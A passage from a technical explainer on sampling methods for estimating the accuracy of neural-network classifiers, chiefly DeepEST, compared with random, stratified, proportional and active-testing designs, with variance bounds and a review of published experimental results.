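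The average of these estimates is close to 5%, although no single estimate is. A rate of 495% is impossible, but it comes from only one of 200 steps, so it raises the final estimate by about 2.5 percentage points.

### Adaptive web sampling

DeepEST's design comes from surveys of people and animals that are rare and live in clusters. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) proposed sampling more heavily near places where a survey has already found high values. Such designs required the surveyor to cover each cluster completely, which made the final sample size hard to control. *Adaptive Web Sampling* (Thompson, 2006) removed that requirement. With probability d, the surveyor follows a link from someone already in the sample, and otherwise picks a new person at random. DeepEST uses the same selection formula, with r in place of d, and the same step-by-step estimator.

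One of Thompson's test populations was a group of 595 people at risk of HIV in Colorado Springs, linked by drug use. The surveyor learns about a person's links only by interviewing that person, so each interview reveals new leads. In DeepEST, all the risk scores are available before the first label, so labeling reveals nothing comparable.

Thompson also improved the estimator, but DeepEST does not use the improvement. The order in which units entered the sample carries no information about the population, so the improved version averages the estimate over all the orders in which the surveyor could have drawn the same units. Samples of more than about ten units have too many orders to list, so Thompson used simulation for them. Without the averaging, the estimator can be noisy and can even give proportions above one.

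The other test population was a flock of wintering ducks, unevenly spread over 50 plots of a wildlife refuge. Estimates from samples of 20 plots were most precise when the surveyor picked the first 13 or 14 at random before following links. This design was 75% more efficient than random sampling. When the sample started with very few random plots, Thompson found it better to explore more widely than to focus. DeepEST starts with a single random draw, and only about 41 of its 200 draws are random.

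### Steps with no active weights

If no unlabelled input has a positive weight, DeepEST's formula divides zero by zero. Thompson's rule is then to draw completely at random, so that each of the M remaining inputs has probability 1/M. Guerriero and colleagues give no rule for this case. If a program drew at random but still recorded a probability of 0.2/M, it would count each new failure as about 5 instead of about 1.

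The published results suggest that such steps did occur. With confidence as the score, DeepEST found an average of 44.57 failures for the digit classifier with 99.05% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.68 over 30 runs. This makes sense if every run labelled the entire flagged region, which contained 44 failures, and then found about half a failure on average among the other inputs. In that case, the region held roughly 90 inputs, and DeepEST would have used them up after about 112 draws. The remaining 88 draws would have had no active weights.

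If the program had recorded the wrong probability for those 88 draws, its estimated failure rates would have averaged about 0.9 percentage points too high, and its precision would have been about a tenth of random sampling's. With the right probability, its precision should have been a little under 0.6 times random sampling's. The reported ratio is 0.81, which is closer to the second figure, so the program probably handled these steps correctly, though confirming this would require checking the code.

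The small spread also fits the 2024 description, in which flagged inputs have weights from the second draw on, much better than it fits one possible reading of the 2021 paper. In that reading, weights become active only after the sample includes a flagged input, and they then cover the whole pool. With 90 flagged inputs among 10,000, it would take about 111 random draws on average to hit the first one, and the number of failures would vary widely from run to run.

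A confident misprediction counts as about 5 if DeepEST draws it before the flagged region runs out and about 1 if it draws it afterwards. The order is pure chance, so Thompson's averaging over orders would be useful here.

### A limit on the error

The random draws put a ceiling on DeepEST's error, however bad the risk score is. Let x be the number of failures not yet found, divided by N. Given the earlier draws, the variance of a step's estimate is

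(sum of zᵢ/qᵢ over the unlabelled inputs) / N² − x²

Every qᵢ is at least 0.2/M, so 1/qᵢ is at most 5M, which is no more than 5N. The sum includes xN failures, so the first term is at most 5x and the variance is at most 5x − x². This expression grows with x, and x can't exceed θ, so the variance of any step is at most 5θ − θ².

Thompson notes that the step estimates are uncorrelated, although they are not independent. Averaging n of them therefore divides the variance by n, as it does for independent draws:

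RMSE ≤ √((5θ − θ²)/n)

With a failure rate of 5% and 200 labels, the limit is 3.52 percentage points, about 2.3 times the standard error of a plain random sample. In the worst case, 200 DeepEST labels estimate accuracy about as precisely as 38 random ones. For other values of r, the 5 in the formula for the limit becomes 1/(1 − r).

DeepEST comes close to this limit when almost all the failures are outside the flagged region. The network is then confident about most of its mistakes, and the tester finds few more failures than random sampling would find.

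### When DeepEST beats random sampling

Oversampling a flagged region improves the estimate only if the region's share of the tests stays below its share of the failures. DeepEST's risk-weighted draws put 80% of the tests in the flagged region, and some of its random draws land there too, so a region that makes up a share w of the pool gets 0.8 + 0.2w of the tests. For a small region, DeepEST therefore beats random sampling only if the region contains more than about 80% of all failures. In the running example, where w is 10%, the region must contain more than 82%.

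The next table assumes equal scores within the region and ignores the small gain in precision from drawing without replacement. A random sample of 200 would contain 10 failures on average and give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 1.54 points.

| Failures in flagged region | Failures DeepEST finds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 78 | 0.89 points |
| 90% | 74 | 1.18 points |
| 80% | 66 | 1.62 points |
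| 40% | 34 | 2.74 points |
| 10% (useless score) | 10 | 3.34 points |

This is a demanding condition. With 40% of the failures in the flagged region, DeepEST's estimate is only as precise as one from about 63 random labels. The tester may still think the score is working well, because DeepEST finds more than three times as many failures as random sampling. The condition is less strict when the region is so small that DeepEST labels all of it, because the remaining draws are then ordinary random ones.

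A lower r would make the method safer. With r at 0.5 in the running example, the tester would expect 45 failures instead of 66, the standard error would fall to 1.11 points, and the break-even point would drop to 55%. The most precise estimate comes from r = 1/3, which makes two-thirds of the draws random. Guerriero and colleagues advise tuning r and the thresholds before using DeepEST on other networks.

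### The 2021 experiment

Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five pairs of a network and an image collection. The images came from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and from CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each pool had 10,000 images with known labels, so they could compare the estimates with the true accuracy. They ran every method 30 times on each pair, with 200 labels per run.

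The caption of their comparison table swaps the symbols ρ and π. In the text, ρ is the ratio of failures found and π is relative precision, meaning one method's precision divided by another's. For the first pair, the confidence version found 44.57 failures and random sampling found 1.90. That ratio is 23.46, which is the value in the ρ row, so the text is right.

The table below compares two versions of DeepEST with random sampling. A relative precision above 1 means that DeepEST gave the better estimates.

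| Network and images | Accuracy | Failures: random | Failures: confidence | Failures: combined | Relative precision: confidence | Relative precision: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.05% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.68% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR10 | 80.66% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 93.59% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
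| VGG16, CIFAR100 | 70.48% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The confidence version found between 2.3 and 23.5 times as many failures as random sampling but gave less precise estimates on all five pairs, as the break-even condition predicts. On ConvNet5, the flagged region seems to have contained 44 of the 95 failures (46%), so the other 51 were confident mispredictions.

The combined version found fewer failures than the confidence version on every pair but gave better estimates. It flags a larger region, so its tests are spread more thinly and fewer failures lie outside that region. It was more precise than random sampling on three of the five pairs. Guerriero and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise for testers who have no particular reason to trust one score over the others.

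The surprise scores gave mixed results. The DSA version was more precise than random sampling on one pair, and the LSA version was more precise on three, though by only 4% on one of them. On ConvNet12, the LSA version found 38.07 failures and random sampling found 37.93, so the score barely helped find failures there.

According to the paper's abstract, DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times more mispredictions than existing techniques, with similar and often better precision. Across the 20 comparisons with random sampling (four versions on five pairs), DeepEST found at least five times as many failures in nine, eight of which involve the two digit classifiers, and was more precise in seven.

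Sample size also affected the comparison. Guerriero and colleagues repeated the test with 50 to 800 labels on the most and least accurate networks. On the most accurate one, the combined version's advantage in precision was largest with few labels and mostly disappeared with many. On the least accurate one, random sampling was better with 50 or 100 labels.

### How much of the gain was luck

Thirty repetitions give only a rough measure of precision. If two methods are equally precise and their errors follow a bell curve, the ratio of their measured precisions will still fall below 0.48 or above 2.07 about 5% of the time. Occasional confident mispredictions skew DeepEST's errors, which makes the ratio even less stable. Individually, the confidence version's results of 0.81, 0.63 and 0.63 could easily be chance, but an equally precise method would lose five comparisons in a row only about 3%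 of the time. The 0.14 for VGG16 on CIFAR10 is below the theoretical minimum of 0.19, so if the program records the right probabilities, that result must be partly bad luck.

The three large gains of the combined version must also be partly luck, because the number of failures found limits how precise an estimate can be. Suppose a share φ of the tests fail on average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance per draw is smallest when every failure in the pool has the same chance of selection, and it is then θ²(1 − φ)/φ. Dividing random sampling's variance, θ(1 − θ), by this gives the highest possible relative precision:

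[φ/(1 − φ)] / [θ/(1 − θ)]

The limit is the odds of failure among the tests divided by the odds of failure in the pool. For LeNet5, 12% of the combined version's tests failed, against 1.32% of the pool, which gives a limit of 10.2. Allowing for the random first draw and for drawing without replacement raises it to about 12, but the reported gain was 16.8. The reported gains also exceeded the limits for ConvNet5 (7.9 against about 7) and ConvNet12 (2.8 against about 2.3).

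All three gains are therefore larger than DeepEST could achieve on average. The combined version may well have been better than random sampling on these networks, but a tester shouldn't expect gains of that size.

### Later results

In *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, Guerriero (2022) ran the same algorithm on nine more networks, again with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. The confidence version was less precise than random sampling on eight of them, and the DSA version on all nine. The combined version was more precise on four, one of them by only about 1%, and its largest gain was a factor of 2.3. The difference between the combined version and random sampling was not statistically significant. Later comparisons, including one by Guerriero and colleagues in 2024, were also less favourable to DeepEST than the 2021 experiment.

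In the 2022 thesis, Guerriero also tested DeepEST on networks that make many confident mistakes. Guerriero trained three copies of a digit classifier on data with two labels swapped, such as 2 and 7, so they learned wrong answers, and then tested them on correctly labelled images. They misclassified about a quarter of the images.

| Swapped labels | Typical error, random | Typical error, confidence version | Typical error, combined version |
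|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | 2.9 points | 5.6 points | 5.5 points |
| 5 and 6 | 3.2 points | 7.3 points | 5.4 points |
| 6 and 8 | 2.6 points | 8.0 points | 6.7 points |

With a failure rate of 25%, the theoretical limit for DeepEST is about 7.7 points. The confidence version was close to this limit on two of the three networks, and the difference between its 8.0 and the limit is within the noise of 30 runs. It found nearly twice as many failures as random sampling on all three networks, so you couldn't tell from the failure count that the estimates were so poor.

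In the last part of the thesis, Guerriero simulated a cycle of monitoring, testing and retraining, and chose simple random sampling for the human-labelled tests because the goal was an accurate estimate, not extra failures. Guerriero recommended DeepEST for developers who mainly want to improve a network quickly.

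## Whether one sample can serve both aims

Guerriero's choice of random sampling for an accurate estimate seems inconsistent with the original DeepEST paper. In that paper, Guerriero and colleagues argued that exposing failures and estimating reliability are "not contrasting objectives", so one set of labels can serve both. They gave four reasons, each true only under certain conditions. A representative sample wastes labels on correct predictions, and it tends to overstate accuracy when real use drifts. Risk scores show where the failures are, and weighting removes the bias that comes from sampling more heavily there.

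### Labels that confirm correct predictions

An accuracy estimate needs labels that confirm correct predictions, though they are wasted on a tester who wants failures to study. In the running example, the most precise weighted plan takes 40% of its draws from the flagged region, and about 167 of its 200 labels still confirm correct predictions. Nearly 119 of these lie outside the flagged region, where a tester looking for failures would least like to spend money.

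Whether the two aims conflict depends on the tester's starting plan. In the running example, drawing more of the sample from the flagged region finds more failures and makes the estimate more precise until that region gets 40% of the draws. Beyond that, it still finds more failures but makes the estimate less precise. So a tester who now samples at random can improve on both aims, but one who already has the best plan for estimation can't find more failures this way without losing precision.

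### When real use drifts

Guerriero and colleagues also warn that a sample can match expected use and still give a wrong estimate, because real use may change. This applies to any sample from the pool, however the tester weights it. Suppose the network fails on 5% of the pool but on 12% of the inputs it now receives. The failure rates estimated from a random sample and from a correctly weighted failure-seeking sample will both average 5%, so both methods will overstate the network's current accuracy by an average of 7 points. To correct this, the tester needs a new pool that reflects current use.

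As evidence, they report that random sampling overestimated accuracy in most of their runs at different sample sizes. Their failure counts at 200 labels don't suggest a systematic error. For the most accurate network, random samples contained 1.90 failures on average, exactly the expected number. For the least accurate, they contained 57.3 against an expected 59.0, a gap that could easily arise by chance in 30 runs. When failures are rare, most random samples do give slightly high estimates, but so do most samples from a plan that rarely draws confident mispredictions.

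Drift provides a better argument for failure-seeking. Suppose flagged inputs rise from 10% to 25% of real use, while the failure rates inside and outside the flagged region stay at 40% and 1.1%. The tester can detect the change without labels by scoring new inputs, and can then reweight the old regional results by the new proportions, which gives an overall failure rate of 10.8%. With 20 flagged and 180 other labels, the standard error of this estimate is 2.8 percentage points. With 80 flagged and 120 other labels, it is 1.5 points, because the extra flagged labels measure the region whose share of real use has grown.

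This works only if the failure rate within each region stays the same. That rate can shift when the correct answers change. For example, if the labels 2 and 7 are swapped, the network becomes confidently wrong about inputs it used to get right.

### Scores that fail when they matter most

Guerriero and colleagues concede that no single score works in every case and that confidence is a good guide only if the network is well trained for its actual use.

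Testing more of the inputs a network is least confident about can either lower or raise the variance of an accuracy estimate. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) sorted a pool of handwritten digits into three groups by confidence: the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the last 10%. They took 20%, 40% and 40% of the tests from these groups and weighted the results by group size. For three networks with ordinary training data, the variance was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of random sampling. For three networks trained on data with two digits' labels swapped, it was 2.9 to 3.8 times as high as with random sampling.

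Those figures are about what a useless score would give. If failures are equally common in all three groups, the variance relative to random sampling is

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

The mistrained networks' confidence was therefore almost no help in deciding where to look. Li and colleagues point out that a poor fit between a network and its use is what makes testers want to measure accuracy.

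Weighting can't make up for a bad score, because it removes the bias but not the extra variance.

### The older debate about conventional software

Software engineers debated this question long before it arose for neural networks. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared debug testing, which looks for failures, with operational testing, which draws tests as real use would. It measured each method by how often the program would still fail after programmers had repaired every failure the tests found.

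The model uses failure regions, which are sets of inputs that a single repair fixes. Suppose a program has one region, which real use hits with probability q and a debug test hits with probability d. After T tests, the expected failure rate is q(1 − d)^T with debug testing and q(1 − q)^T with operational testing. Debug testing gives the lower rate whenever d is greater than q, so with one region, the method that finds failures more often also improves the program more.

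With several failure regions, the method more likely to find a failure can be less likely to reach a target failure rate. In one of the paper's examples, a program fails on 1.5% of uses. One large region accounts for 1 percentage point and five small ones for 0.1 points each. Each method gets six tests to bring the failure rate to 1% or less. The debug tester makes one attempt at each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one.

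| | Operational testing | Debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding any failure | 9% | 97% |
| Average failure rate after repair | 1.44% | 1.24% |
| Chance of reaching the target | 5.8% | 4.1% |

The debug tester nearly always finds a failure and improves the program more on average, but is less likely to reach the target. The number of failures found can therefore be misleading even when repair is the only aim. A DNN tester who draws from real inputs avoids part of this problem because every failure in the pool came from actual use. But the failures can still share one cause, as with the 123 film-review mispredictions that fell into only two clusters.

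Frankl and colleagues also argue that debug testing can't demonstrate the reliability it has achieved, because the failure rate in such tests has no necessary relation to the failure rate in use. Weighted methods like DeepEST improve on debug testing as they describe it, because known selection probabilities relate the two rates. The weighted estimate is for the network before repair, though, rather than for the repaired program that their objection concerns.

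The DeepEST paper cites *RELAI testing* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2016) for its claim that the two aims are compatible. RELAI is a technique for assessing and improving conventional programs. Cotroneo and colleagues compared it on four applications with methods built for improvement and methods built for assessment, and reported substantial gains over both. This is encouraging, but they made the two comparisons in separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than if a single set of tests had done better on both aims. The results may also apply less well to neural networks, because programmers can often repair a conventional fault directly, whereas retraining changes a network's behaviour in ways that are harder to predict.

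### Five other designs

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues compare DeepEST with several designs that strike a different balance between failures and precision.

Li, Cao and colleagues proposed cross-entropy sampling (CES), which tries to make the sample resemble the pool in the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, the neurons just before the final prediction. CES doesn't look for failures. The tester divides each neuron's output range into 20 sections and calculates the share of the pool in each. Cross-entropy measures how badly the sample's shares match. If 70% of the pool falls in one section and 30% in another, a sample with the same split has a cross-entropy of 0.61, while a 50/50 sample has 0.69. The algorithm starts with 30 random inputs. It then generates 300 random groups of five, adds the group that gives the lowest average cross-entropy over all neurons, and repeats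 this until the budget runs out.

The CES estimate is the raw pass rate. Li and colleagues call it unbiased, but their argument requires the sample to match the pool's distribution, and a small sample can match it only roughly. The search may also favour some inputs over others, and nobody calculates by how much. In the 2021 experiments, CES found an average of 33.8 failures on one network, where an unbiased sample would average 38.7. The gap is nearly seven standard errors, so CES was biased there, overestimating the network's accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

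Simple unequal probability sampling (SUPS) is the proportional method from earlier sections, which draws each input with probability proportional to its score. It draws with replacement, so about 12 of its 200 draws in the running example would repeat an input the tester had already labelled.

RHC-S avoids the repeats. It takes its name from the statisticians Rao, Hartley and Cochran, and works in three steps:

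1. The tester splits the pool at random into as many equal groups as there are tests, here 200 groups of 50.
2. The tester draws one input from each group, with probability proportional to its score within the group.
3. Each failure counts as the group's total score divided by the input's own score.

In the running example, an average group has a total score of 2.5, so a flagged failure gets a weight of 6.25 and any other failure gets 225, the same weights as in the fixed 160/40 split. Avoiding repeats lowers the standard error only from 1.54 to 1.53 points. Confident mispredictions therefore cause the same problem for RHC-S as for SUPS.

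Stratified simple random sampling (SSRS) groups inputs with similar scores and then samples at random within each group. Guerriero and colleagues form ten groups and use a version of Neyman allocation to decide how many tests to draw from each. True Neyman allocation depends on the spread of the outcomes, which is unknown before labelling, so they use the spread of the scores instead.

The spread of the scores can be a poor substitute for the spread of the outcomes. If every input in a group has a 50% chance of failing, the outcomes are as variable as possible, but the scores may all be the same. Suppose the scores in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.15 in the flagged region and 0.002 elsewhere, as they might if the network is very sure of most predictions. With these two regions as its groups, SSRS would put 89% of the tests in the flagged region, and the standard error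 would be 2.07 points, which is larger than with random sampling. Neyman allocation based on the true spread of the outcomes would put 34% there and give a standard error of 1.01 points.

Gradient-based sampling (GBS) chooses the group for each test as it goes along. It picks the group where one more label would reduce the variance of the estimate fastest, which is the one with the largest value of

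(group size × standard deviation of outcomes) / labels so far

If the tester knew the standard deviations, this rule would lead to Neyman allocation. But a tester who estimates them from the labels can get a poor accuracy estimate when failures are rare. After 20 labels outside the flagged region, there is an 80% chance that the tester has seen no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so under the rule the tester runs no more tests there. If the tester stops at 20 labels in that case and otherwise continues to 130, the accuracy estimate is about 0.7 points too high on average, because the tester keeps testing only where failures have already turned up. Liu, Liu and colleagues prevent this in their 2026 method by adding a constant to each group's standard deviation.

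### Splitting the budget

A simpler approach is to use two samples. The tester labels 100 inputs drawn at random for the estimate and uses the other 100 labels on flagged inputs. The random sample gives a standard error of 2.18 percentage points regardless of how good the score is. It contains about 5 failures, and the flagged sample adds about 40.

Keeping the halves separate lets the tester choose the failure-seeking half in any way, including from the top of a ranking or on a hunch, because that half plays no part in the estimate. The random half also allows an exact confidence interval, which is valid even when the sample is small. With 5 failures in 100 labels, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 88.7% to 98.4%, which is too wide to show whether the network meets a 93% requirement.

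If the tester draws the flagged half at random within the region, its labels can also improve the estimate. Weighting all 200 labels by their overall selection probabilities gives a standard error of 1.11 points, roughly half the error from using the random half alone, and the tester still finds the same failures. If the score is useless, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.10 points, still slightly better than the random half alone. In the worst case, where the flagged region contains no failures, the standard error is 2.21 points, which is 0.03 points higher than with the random half alone.

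Labels from the top of a ranking can also contribute a little. After labelling the top 100 inputs, the tester knows exactly how many of them fail. If the tester then draws 100 at random from the other 9,900, the estimate is

θ̂ = (failures in the top 100 + 9,900 × failure share in the random sample) / 10,000

This estimate is unbiased because every unlabelled input had the same chance of selection. With 40 failures in the top 100, the standard error is 2.08 points.

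The table compares these plans in the running example, assuming the scores are the true failure probabilities. It leaves out CES, whose precision depends on the hidden layer.

| Plan for 200 labels | Expected failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 10 | 1.54 points |
| Stratified, proportional allocation | 10 | 1.30 points |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 29 | 1.01 points |
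| Half random, half flagged, all weighted together | 45 | 1.11 points |
| Half random, half flagged, kept separate | 45 | 2.18 points |
| RHC-S | 62 | 1.53 points |
| SUPS | 64, including repeats | 1.54 points |

Neyman allocation gives the best estimate and finds nearly three times as many failures as random sampling. Weighting the two halves together is 0.1 points less precise but finds about 16 more failures than Neyman allocation, so it looks like the better choice for a tester who wants both.

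### Active testing

Machine-learning researchers approached the problem through active learning, in which a model's developers choose which training examples to label. *Active Testing* applies the same idea to test examples. Its main addition is a surrogate, a second model that predicts the correct answers. To estimate accuracy, the tester draws each input with probability proportional to the surrogate's estimate of the chance that the tested network is wrong. This makes active testing a failure-seeking method, though its purpose is estimation.

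A surrogate model can reveal mistakes that the network's own uncertainty does not. For an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, sampling by the network's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling. The surrogate that gave the best estimates was a random forest, which needs much less computation than a neural network, apparently because its mistakes differed from the network's. On a larger task, classifying photographs into 100 classes, the network's own uncertainty understated the loss on some inputs by orders of magnitude. A group of similar networks, trained separately, identified most of these inputs.

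The tester draws without replacement and corrects for the selection with a weight that depends on the step. If the tester makes M draws in all and draw number m picks an input that had probability q, the weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

With equal probabilities, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. When the tester labels the whole pool, M equals N, so every weight is again 1 and the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the weights are close to the Hansen–Hurwitz ones. On the first draw of the 80/20 plan, a flagged failure counts as 0.14 instead of 0.125, and an unflagged failure counts as 4.43 instead of 4.5.

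Active testing with a group of networks as the surrogate needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler image collections and about half as many on the 100-class one. The gains were similar for estimating accuracy, which is surprising because sampling in proportion to calibrated failure probabilities should gain nothing for right-or-wrong outcomes. One possible explanation is that averaging several networks gives less extreme probabilities, which brings the sampling plan closer to the square-root rule. A minimum selection probability for every input has the same effect. The comparison also uses median errors, which can hide rare large errors.

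Berrada and colleagues adapted the method to large language models, where retraining a surrogate after every label would take too much computation. They put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and left it unchanged. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide tests of a model ten times larger, sometimes without needing the larger model's predictions. On text-classification tasks with the older Llama 2 models, the estimate's error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. Because they measure error as a median squared error, random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match this.

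The exception was a film-review task on which the larger surrogate did badly. The researchers traced this to the dataset's many wrong labels. A wrong label on an easy input looks like a confident misprediction and can get the same large weight. A tester who uses unequal weights should therefore have someone check the labels of surprising failures.

They also judge the estimate from a single run by resampling its weighted losses many times and measuring how much the average varies. Their nominal 95% intervals for the estimation error contained the true error 88% of the time. Resampling can't reveal a kind of failure that is missing from the original sample, so the check is weakest when confident mispredictions are rare.

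### Starting from predictions

A tester can also use predictions in the estimate itself. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) bases the estimate entirely on them. As Berrada and colleagues describe the method, the surrogate predicts the network's loss on every input in the pool, and the estimate is the average of these predictions. The tester uses labels only to improve the surrogate. This removes the noise that large weights cause, but nothing corrects the estimate if the surrogate is wrong. Berrada and colleagues therefore preferred weighting for their own, cruder surrogates.

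Prediction-powered inference applies Basu's construction to a random sample. The estimate is the average guess over the pool plus the average value of outcome minus guess in the sample.

Suppose a random sample of 200 contains 26 flagged inputs with 12 failures and 174 others with 2 failures. The raw failure share is 7%. The guessed failure rates, 0.4 for flagged inputs and 0.011 for others, average 5% over the pool but 6.2% over this sample, because the sample has a larger share of flagged inputs than the pool does. Adding the 0.8-point difference between 7% and 6.2% to the pool average gives an estimate of 5.8%. The tester still finds only about 10 failures on average, because the sample is random.

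Active statistical inference is another method for choosing which inputs to label. It uses the √(p(1 − p)) rule for estimates that start from guesses. The table shows how often each rule would draw an input with a 98% chance of failing, relative to one with a 40% chance.

| Rule | Relative chance of selection |
|---|---|
| Proportional to p | 2.5 |
| Proportional to √p | 1.6 |
| Proportional to √(p(1 − p)) | 0.3 |

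A developer collecting failures would want the 98% input most, but this rule rarely selects it. Such inputs exist. In Zhang and colleagues' classification settings, 84% of the inputs DSA selected were failures.

Recent work mostly aims at estimation, including the methods of Li, Zrnic and Candès, *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. These methods find failures as a by-product, and as their predictions improve, labeling the inputs that a developer most wants helps the estimate less.

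### Reusing the labels for retraining

Inputs that make a good test may not make good training data. *Active Testing* explains that active learning avoids inputs whose correct answer is inherently uncertain, such as a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, because more training can't resolve the uncertainty. A tester has to include them, since the network's errors on them count towards its failure rate. In one experiment, a selection rule popular in active learning gave worse estimates than sampling by the network's uncertainty.

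Even if the same inputs suit both aims, they can be used to estimate only the accuracy the network had before it was retrained on them. Suppose a developer retrains the network on the 200 inputs from the 80/20 draw and it then gets all of them right. The weighted estimate of its accuracy is 100%, with a standard error of zero. But the network may have learned just those 200 answers, and it could still fail on close to 5% of the rest of the pool. No weights can fix this, because the labelled inputs no longer represent the unlabelled ones, which the network wasn't trained on.

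Testing the new network only on the old network's failures is also misleading. The old network got all of them wrong, so the new one can't do worse, and the test leaves out the inputs the old network got right, where any new mistakes would be.

The developer could hold back a random half of the labelled inputs. Because the correct answers don't depend on which network is being tested, this half, with its original sampling weights, still gives an unbiased estimate for the retrained network. But this leaves only about 32 failures for training, and the sampling plan becomes less suitable as retraining reduces failures in the flagged region. Suppose retraining lowers the failure rate there from 40% to 10% and changes nothing elsewhere. The overall failure rate is now 2%, and half of the remaining failures are outside the region. The 100 held-back labels give a standard error of 2.14 percentage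 points, compared with 1.40 for a simple random sample of 100 inputs.

New labels from the rest of the old pool avoid the memory problem but need a correction, because the 80/20 draw reduced the flagged share of the pool from 10% to 8.6%. If the failure rates in the flagged and unflagged regions hadn't changed, the estimated overall failure rate from a random sample of the remaining inputs would average 4.4% instead of 5%. Weighting the two regions by their original sizes removes this bias.

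A new pool is better still, and Guerriero and colleagues used a new pool in each of the eight rounds of their 2023 experiment. They added the inputs that DeepEST had selected to both the training set and a verification set, used to check each network before release. After labels 2 and 7 were swapped, the verification set gave poor estimates of accuracy. Accuracy on this set was 83.3% in the fifth round, when true accuracy was 72.6%, and 81.8% in the seventh, when true accuracy was 88.8%. The first gap probably came from older images with the original labels, and the second would make sense if the selected images were harder than average. In the fifth and sixth rounds, they also drew new DeepEST samples of 500 from the new pools, and the average of the weighted estimates was within one percentage point of true accuracy both times.

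## What the comparative experiments found

In *DeepSample*, the first broad comparison of these methods, Guerriero and colleagues ran eight of them on 11 networks with budgets of 50 to 800 labels. They repeated each combination 30 times, for 33,000 runs in total. Two later comparisons used text and source code instead of images. Most of the results fit the theory, but some of the later ones contradict it so clearly that the experiments' code probably did not do what the papers describe.

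### Eight methods on 11 networks

Nine of the networks classify images, and the other two predict steering angles. Three of the classifiers recognise handwritten digits, with accuracies of 90.3% to 94.8%. Three sort photographs into 10 classes (65.1% to 79.0%), and three sort them into 100 classes (57.4% to 66.3%). The table shows the average number of failures among 200 labelled images for the classifiers, with confidence as the risk score.

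| Method | How it chooses tests | Digits | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEST | mostly from the flagged region | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |
| RHC-S | in proportion to the score, no repeats | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| SUPS | in proportion to the score | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| 2-UPS | risky groups first, then at random | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| SSRS | more from groups with varied scores | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
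| GBS | where a label should reduce variance most | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
| CES | to resemble the pool | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Random sampling | with equal probability | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |

On digits, the top four methods found about five times as many failures as random sampling. With 100 classes they found less than twice as many, but those networks fail on about 39% of inputs, so even a sample made up entirely of failures would contain only two and a half times as many as a random one.

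DeepEST and 2-UPS gave the worst accuracy estimates. Guerriero and colleagues expected this of DeepEST because its main aim is to expose failures, although in 2021 they had presented it as a way both to expose failures and to estimate accuracy. The error of 2-UPS spiked when it drew confident mispredictions. With confidence as the score, DeepEST found only about ten more failures than SUPS on digits and at most a couple more on photographs.

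DeepEST had a clearer advantage with the distance-based surprise score, DSA. On digits, it found 73.0 failures and SUPS found 24.7. SUPS has no threshold, and the rescaled DSA scores probably vary too little between inputs to make it select many more of the risky ones.

Mildly favoring likely failures when choosing test inputs can improve the estimate, as the square-root rule shows. This may be why DSA gave the lowest RMSE in 112 of 270 comparisons between scores, against 85 for likelihood-based surprise (LSA) and 73 for confidence. But confidence found the most failures in 243 of the 270.

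On digits, SUPS was about as precise as random sampling, as theory predicts for a calibrated score. On the 100-class photographs, with confidence as the score, random sampling, SSRS and GBS gave significantly better estimates than the other methods, including SUPS. Overconfidence would explain this, because it makes an input's chance of being drawn rise more than proportionally with its chance of failure.

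### Rankings and a hidden bias

Guerriero and colleagues also counted how often each method was among the three best estimators in 24 combinations of conditions. SSRS was in the top three in 22, random sampling and GBS in 12 each, SUPS in 11, and DeepEST in none. They write that CES never made the top three either, but in their table it ranks first by RMSE for the steering networks.

SSRS's top-three place in 22 of 24 combinations is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The combinations divide the same runs by task, budget, dataset and risk score, so each run counts several times. A top-three place also doesn't show how large the lead was, and on digits the significance tests found no significant difference between SSRS and random sampling.

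The failure counts show that CES was biased here, as it was in the 2021 experiments. The table compares its counts on the 100-class photographs with the average for an unbiased sample.

| Labels | Failures CES found | Expected failures | Accuracy overestimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.7 | 19.6 | about 0 |
| 200 | 70.4 | 78.3 | 4.0 points |
| 800 | 270.5 | 313.3 | 5.4 points |

The bias grows with the number of labelled tests. The 30 random tests that CES starts with make up 60% of a sample of 50 but less than 4% of a sample of 800. The rest come from its search, which on these networks seems to select too many inputs that the network gets right. For one of the three networks, CES had a larger RMSE with 800 labels than with 50.

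### Steering angles

For the steering networks, Guerriero and colleagues estimated the mean squared error instead of a failure rate. In theory, failure-seeking helps more with estimating squared error than with estimating a failure rate.

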